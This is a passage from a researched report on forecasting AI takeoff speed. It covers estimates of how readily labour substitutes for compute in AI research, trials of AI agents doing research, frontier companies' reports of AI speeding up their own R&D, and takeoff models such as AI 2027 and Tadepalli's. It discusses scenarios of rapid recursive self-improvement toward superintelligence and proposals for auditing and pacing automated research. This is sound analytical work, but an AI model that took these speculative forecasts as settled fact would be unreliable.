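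log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimated σ of 2.58 implies that a company buys about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute.

In the formula, a unit of compute is equally useful in every year. But researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the biggest ones, in which case each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run. This adds the term (1 − σ) × log(training compute) to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

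The same purchases can support both answers. In a hypothetical case, the price of compute falls by 90% over some years, the largest models need 100 times as much compute as before, and wages stay the same. A company keeps its staff constant and buys 100 times as much compute.

| What the company buys | Change in price | Change in quantity per employee | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of compute | One tenth | 100 times as many | 2 |
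| Near-frontier experiments | 10 times as expensive | No change | 0 |

The company either bought much more of something that had become cheap or kept paying for something expensive that it needed.

Whitfill and Wu's data are rough. They took headcounts from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites, and compute prices from chip rental prices. For research compute, they had only a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute. Using the wrong ratio would not change the estimate of σ if the true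 ratio was constant, but it could change it a lot if the true ratio drifted over the years.

The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the equation accounts for training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount. The estimate near zero therefore means only that companies with a given amount of training compute didn't have noticeably fewer staff when wages were higher relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

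| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only price differences linked to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 is below 1, so a different way of calculating compute prices removes the evidence that labour can readily replace compute.

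This is the clearest case of structural uncertainty in the research on AI takeoff. The two main estimates are 2.58 and −0.10, and their standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42 including the uncertainty in the data, are far too small to explain the difference. Averaging the estimates would give about 1.2, which neither version supports. A forecaster who can't choose between them should give some probability to each and accept that the forecast will have two separate peaks.

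More years of the same data may not help decide between the raw-compute and near-frontier versions. Compute has become cheaper while the largest models have grown, and both versions fit that pattern, just as different splits of the credit between compute and software fit their joint growth. One argument for the near-frontier version is that adding training compute to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the fixed ratio between research and training compute weakens that argument, because it ties the added variable to the quantity being explained. A period in which compute kept getting cheaper while the largest models stopped growing would be more informative.

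Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments or any other input is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of compute, a larger workforce may not be able to divide up the work. The usual research model sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, build and test improvements, and some of those steps depend on the results of others.

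Trammell therefore adds another input, the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining research, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them. If coordination technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual model is right. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

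Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one AI tend to share its blind spots, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some experiments also consist of computations that must run one after another, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Nobody has measured how quickly these limits weaken as technology improves.

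### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from historical data and should run experiments instead. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. They also proposed testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better training data.

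Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute teams inside AI companies receive. Because this would be expensive, they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would need very accurate answers. If compute accounts for two thirds of spending and doubling both inputs doubles progress, the formula for research effort gives these gains:

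| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 2.6 | 30% | 64% | 100% |

Few managers could reliably tell a 20% gain from a 30% one. The effects of a tenfold increase in labour would be easier to tell apart, because research effort would rise by a factor of 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 2.6.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas over time. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

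### Trials so far

The best-known randomised trial, which METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, varied AI help rather than compute. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39%).

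METR (2026) then reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these figures unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find developers willing to work without it. Some refused to take part for this reason, and between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

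Neither trial could have measured σ. An 18% cut in working time is equivalent to having 22% more labour, which would raise research effort by about the same amount, 6 or 7%, whether σ is 0.5 or 2.6.

Tests of AI agents working alone avoid the problem of people refusing to take part. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024 the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for a single run, including the cost of experiments, and the best of them cut the training time by a further 1 to 1.5%. METR used interviews and an AI's estimates of the work involved to calculate that each 1% improvement had recently taken people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour.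 It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and above its horizon an agent would achieve less than people given the same budget. The best model's horizon would be $120 if each 1% improvement by people cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, probably because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully. By contrast, two leading volunteers had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This suggests careful thought can replace many experiments, at least on a model that trains in under two minutes. The volunteers' effort per 1% improvement also stayed about the same as they cut the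 training time from three minutes to one and a half. METR notes that this would put β near zero, the borderline for continued acceleration when σ is below 1, but doubts this pattern would hold over a wider range.

METR did not vary the compute budget at random, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, shows why that matters. Runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher even when the agent and the model were the same, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But an agent whose search is going well may keep going, so the good results could have caused the higher compute use.

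Newer test environments make it easier to run a proper experiment. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a total budget for generating data, training models and testing them, and experimenters can change the budget while holding everything else fixed. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments with a budget of 40 hours on one chip, while a separate AI writes all the code. If better researchers get much more out of the same 40 hours, skill can replace some compute. An experiment that combined the two designs and varied both the number of researchers and the budget would provide an estimate of σ. No published trial appears to have done this yet.

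Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers could repeat such a trial until chance variation averages out. Suppose that identical runs typically differ by a factor of two. With 24 runs by one agent and 24 by a team of ten, all on the same compute budget, the standard error of the measured speed-up would be about 22%, which is small enough to distinguish a 1.4-fold speed-up from a 3.2-fold one.

### What small trials would leave open

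Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over what happens as the largest models grow, so a precise σ for NanoGPT would not settle the disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving teams the same compute budget and asking them to improve models of several sizes. Teams should make about as much progress on large models as on small ones if raw compute is what matters, but less progress on larger models if they need near-frontier experiments. The answer also depends on how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small tests, and future AI systems may be much better at that than today's researchers. Only a few companies could afford to extend the test to the largest models.

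Short trials also can't show how quickly ideas run out over years of work. An agent may do well on a familiar problem because its developer trained it on the published solutions. Researchers also tend to choose problems with a clear score that is easy to check, and AI agents are likely to do best on these. Cunningham and colleagues show that such success could contribute little to overall progress. If half of the compute used in training goes to processes that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency.

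## What AI companies' own measurements show

A controlled trial covers only a small part of AI research, while the companies that build the leading models have records of the whole process. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported how AI was affecting their own research.

### What the companies reported

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a new Claude model as without AI.

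Anthropic also tracked how well Claude does parts of the research itself:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the code that trains a small AI model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Finish open-ended coding tasks without correction | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggest a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

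A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the first task. But the speed-up depends on how slow the original code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. For the last task, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, another copy of Claude preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models have better research judgment than older ones, but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

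In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

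OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, the same month. It has also reported that its staff use AI in nearly every part of the company, though its GPT-6 model still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tadepalli complains that each developer reports different statistics, and that nobody knows whether those statistics are the ones that matter for forecasting a software intelligence explosion.

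Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, said in an interview covered by The News International in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than the index, but the index may be slow to show a recent change.

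### Why code is a poor measure of research speed

Google DeepMind's October report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress. Researchers also choose problems, wait for experiments and interpret results. If coding used to take a fraction c of their time and AI makes it k times as fast, their work speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/k)

| Share of time once spent on coding | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
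|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The law also helps to interpret the eightfold rise in code. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, imagined a company where coding once took half of everyone's time and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. However fast coding became, the company could at most double its output of code. An eightfold rise would then mean that the mix had changed and that people were producing code they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. An engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they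 did not move research forward by four years. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

The rise from 1% to 26% of research work is closer to what forecasters need, but it has the same weakness. If AI took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people used the saved time to do the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have done without AI.

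Asking staff how much faster they work avoids the need to count code, but the answers depend on their judgment. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

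### An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured results instead of activity. Over eleven weeks, a small team reviewed Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

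That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for released models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

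METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that part of the progress comes from growth in training compute. If software supplies half, it must improve three times as fast for the total to double. But software research needs experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and compute for experiments stays fixed, labour must become 3², or nine, times as productive. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure has to keep growing, and Cotra guesses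 that it is now about 10. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

Others disagree about this conversion, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows:

| Source | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5-fold |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research reads it | About 8-fold |
| Cotra | 4- to 9-fold at first, about 10-fold after several months |
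| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | About 40-fold |

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Cotra's calculation assumes is 1. If σ were 0.5, with labour and compute still equally important, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. So if AI labour has doubled Anthropic's pace, that is evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments. The evidence is weak for now, because METR's range includes speed-ups below 1.5 and Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

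### How soon the data could settle the question

Suppose that a company has fully automated its research and keeps its compute fixed. Let β be 1, so that r equals λ, and let the first doubling of software efficiency take 4.5 months, the figure that Chan and colleagues use. The research model then gives:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 3.7 months |
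| Third doubling | 5.9 months | 3.0 months |
| Total | 16 months | 11 months |
| Final pace relative to the start | 0.66 | 1.9 |

By the third doubling, one company takes twice as long as the other. If a company can measure each doubling time to within about 20%, a typical set of results would favour the true value of r over the other by about 20 to 1. Telling the two values apart would take about a year, whereas it took decades of simulated climate records to separate plausible values of climate sensitivity.

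Whether that is early enough depends on who has to act. If r is 1.3, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 22 months, so a company that learned the answer after 11 months would have almost 11 more, which is enough time to change its plans. A government starting from nothing would struggle to pass a law in that time, and Anthropic notes that the trust and technology needed to verify past arms-control agreements took decades to build. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

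If its measurements were less accurate, the company would use up much of the remaining time gathering enough evidence. With errors of 40%, the results after three doublings would favour the true value by only about 2 to 1. The company would need five doublings to reach 20 to 1, and would then have about six months left.

Values of r closer to the threshold take longer to tell apart. To distinguish an r of 0.95 from one of 1.05 with errors of 20%, the company would need about nine doublings, or three to four years. But the delay would matter less, because by then progress would have slowed to 0.73 times its initial speed in the first case and sped up to 1.4 times in the second.

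The example also assumes that the company can recognise a doubling of efficiency when it occurs, which will be harder if benchmarks become too easy. Data from before full automation could give an earlier warning, and METR tries to use such data this way in its assessment. But during that period people still direct the research, and the compute it uses is still growing.

### A quantity that people can change

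Climate sensitivity stays nearly the same while scientists study it, but the returns to AI research (r) may change because researchers change their methods. The success of reinforcement learning has already made older estimates less relevant, and a new design for AI models could raise r again. If current methods approach their limits, r will fall. A company might therefore measure r accurately over three doublings and still be wrong about the next three.

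Investment can also hide the value of r. In the example, progress at a company with an r of 0.8 should slow down. But suppose the company expands the computers that run its AI researchers 3.7-fold during the three doublings, which is about how much OpenAI's spending on compute grew each year after 2022. Its final pace would be 1.9 times the starting pace, the same as for a company with an r of 1.3 and no new computers. Anyone who sees only the rate of progress could mistake a spending boom for a software intelligence explosion. The consequences for society might be similar at first, but the boom would slow when the money ran out.

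Companies and governments may also decide to slow down. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common capability limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their AI systems well enough. Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, though he doubts that prediction loss is a good basis for a limit. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

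A forecast of a fast takeoff could therefore help prevent one. If governments responded to the forecast by limiting compute, the slow progress that followed would not show that the forecasters had overestimated r. Climate scientists deal with a similar problem by projecting temperatures separately for different emissions paths. Forecasts of takeoff speed are easier to check if they likewise state how much compute and what limits they assume. Anthropic says it would expect its September measurements to change if companies coordinated on pace.

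### Secrecy and selective reporting

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

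The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but didn't say how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a later filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

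Companies have reasons to bias such figures in both directions. A high estimate may impress investors, while a low one may help the company avoid new regulation or its own safety requirements. Companies can also mislead by choosing what to publish, even if every number is correct. For example, a company that finds no speed-up may not mention it.

METR had far more access than the public, but Anthropic could redact anything confidential from METR's assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence but couldn't show it. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

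Outsiders still lose the chance to find mistakes. Lewis found a coding error in the 2020 climate assessment because he could repeat its calculation, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the calculation behind the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report a standard set of figures to officials and independent auditors. This would protect trade secrets better than publishing the figures. Some would help estimate whether an explosion is likely, such as how much compute, data and long training runs hold back progress. Others would help detect one that had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes. Companies would also report any incidents involving the AI systems that do their research, and how they oversee those systems. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover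 AI that companies use only internally or don't specify which indicators to report.

Reports are only as reliable as the company that writes them, so Chan and colleagues also propose placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and banks. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research. Anthropic has said it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its own risk staff's.

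Tadepalli's simulations suggest asking AI companies first for the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and the companies could measure it directly by retraining older models.

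## Forecasts that combine the estimates

Forecasting takeoff speed requires a single model that combines the returns to research, the supply of compute and the first effects of automation. Several groups have built such models since 2023, and comparing their results shows whether the range of forecasts has narrowed.

### Takeoff forecasts from 2023 to 2026

*What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as the time from AI that has a huge impact but is below human level to AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks. The main input to Davidson's model was the gap in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) between AI that can do 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research and AI that can do all of them. With Davidson's settings, the model forecast human-level AI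 in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and software then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and Davidson's model with updated inputs gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, started from a more capable AI. It assumed that in March 2027 a company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best engineer's coding work much faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. For each step from there to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up.

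| Step | Time needed by humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times |
| To a researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times |
| To superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times |

At about 80 times human speed, roughly the middle of the range for the second step, 19 years of human research would take about three months. The median in the simulations was four months. For the whole takeoff, the median was about one year, with an 80% range from three months to more than 70 years, assuming no growth in training compute.

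Forethought's forecast of August 2025 had no final milestone. It started when AI could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It then asked how many years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into the following year if compute stayed fixed. The simulations drew three main inputs at random:

- the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
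- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the remaining room for improvement, from a million-fold to ten-million-billion-fold.

The result was about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so with compute fixed, software must improve six times as fast to fit three years of overall progress into one. If r were 1 and the initial speed-up lasted all year, that speed-up would have to be at least sixfold. Forethought's distribution gives a 60% chance of a speed-up that large, so the headline figure would be about the same without further acceleration.

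The evidence for the speed-up was thin. Asked directly how much faster overall progress would become, five researchers gave an average answer of 5 times. Their answers about separate sources of improvement implied 14 times. Forethought converts these figures into software speed-ups of 10 and 28 times, so the wording of the question made almost as much difference as many of the technical disputes.

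### The AI Futures Project's revisions

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's model. The new one starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder. The new model lets compute grow during takeoff and puts more emphasis on research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments.

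In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only research taste improves. Each doubling is shorter than the last in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

Lifland then adjusted the results by judgment. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, which Lifland raised to 30%. Lifland raised the chance of getting there in less than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

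The takeoff forecasts have changed less since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, but made only small changes to the takeoff forecasts. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland gave a median takeoff of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

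| Forecast | Start | End | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Fixed | Median 1 year; 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Fully automated AI research | Three years of progress | Fixed | 60% chance of one year or less |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Growing | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
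| Lifland, interview published in August 2026 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Growing | Median 2 years, 80th percentile about 10 |

Between the first and last rows, the median doubled and the long tail became much shorter, but neither change clearly shows that forecasters learned more about takeoff speed. Measuring takeoff from an earlier starting point raises the median. The shorter tail comes partly from letting compute grow, because more chips can carry AI to superintelligence even if software progress fades. The AI Futures Project gives this as the reason its new model assigns less probability to very slow takeoffs. The shorter tail therefore depends on a forecast of investment as well as of the returns to research.

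In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project again changed what its forecasts mean. They now describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the project had not said clearly whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed the dates did not. The project also began accounting for the time needed to train each new system, which Ord calls the generation time. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

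One of the project's three forecasters also limited takeoff length by hand. Each simulation had an equal chance of a two-year, five-year or ten-year cap, or no cap, to allow for automated hardware research. A quarter of the simulations also had a six-month minimum to allow for unknown delays. Both limits are reasonable guesses, and they narrow the published range without any new measurement.

### Objections to the precision

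AI 2027 gave a month for each milestone, although its estimate of the human research time needed for the last step ranged from 2.4 years to a million years. Its makers later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

The dates also depend on choices that data can't yet settle. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to a parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and it suggests using direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research. By mid-2026 the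 AI Futures Project preferred a similar measure, the speed-up in coding.

Errors in the model have mattered as much as errors in the data. The December 2025 revision delayed the projected date of a superhuman coder, with parameters set to their medians, by three to five years. If the delay is five years, new parameter estimates account for about one of them. About two more come from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. The rest comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and from including compute for experiments. Lifland told AXRP that outside critics had found real problems in the AI 2027 timelines model, but he rejected the argument that such models have little value.

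Modelers defend these forecasts as a way to expose assumptions that an intuitive forecast would hide. That is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't show that the model's error bars are reliable. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about individual parameters. A simulation that varies only the parameters leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

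### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, differs in structure from most earlier models, which treat research labour as a single quantity. In those models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

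Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

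A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. For each doubling of cumulative research input, the supply of AI labour must more than double, and so must the most research that the human staff could support with unlimited AI labour. The simulations used these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
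| Yearly growth in research staff | 2.4-fold | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Yearly growth in time horizon | 6.9-fold | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Software's share of that growth | 46% | 31 to 71% |
| Human-only work that AI takes over when the horizon doubles | 60% | 30 to 73% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms, the calculation is:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / staff growth = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

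capability returns = k × software share × horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

= 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon reduces the share of that work only humans can do by a factor of 2^k, or about 2.5.

Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
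|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In another 37%, only slow efficiency progress prevented an explosion, and in 7% only slow capability progress did. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli doesn't call the 49% a probability. The input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, not to represent anyone's beliefs after weighing it. The data are also noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because it depends on which of the two returns is lower, not on whether either exceeds 1. Efficiency returns were lower in 80% of draws.

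Some inputs are less certain than their ranges suggest. The estimate of k comes from only 15 of METR's timed tasks, those that took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took more than one hour reduces k from 1.31 to 0.52, and the capability returns from about 3.5 to 1.4. Staff growth is a bigger problem because both returns depend on it. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies since late 2022, but also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the efficiency returns would be above 4.

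### What the variance analysis measures

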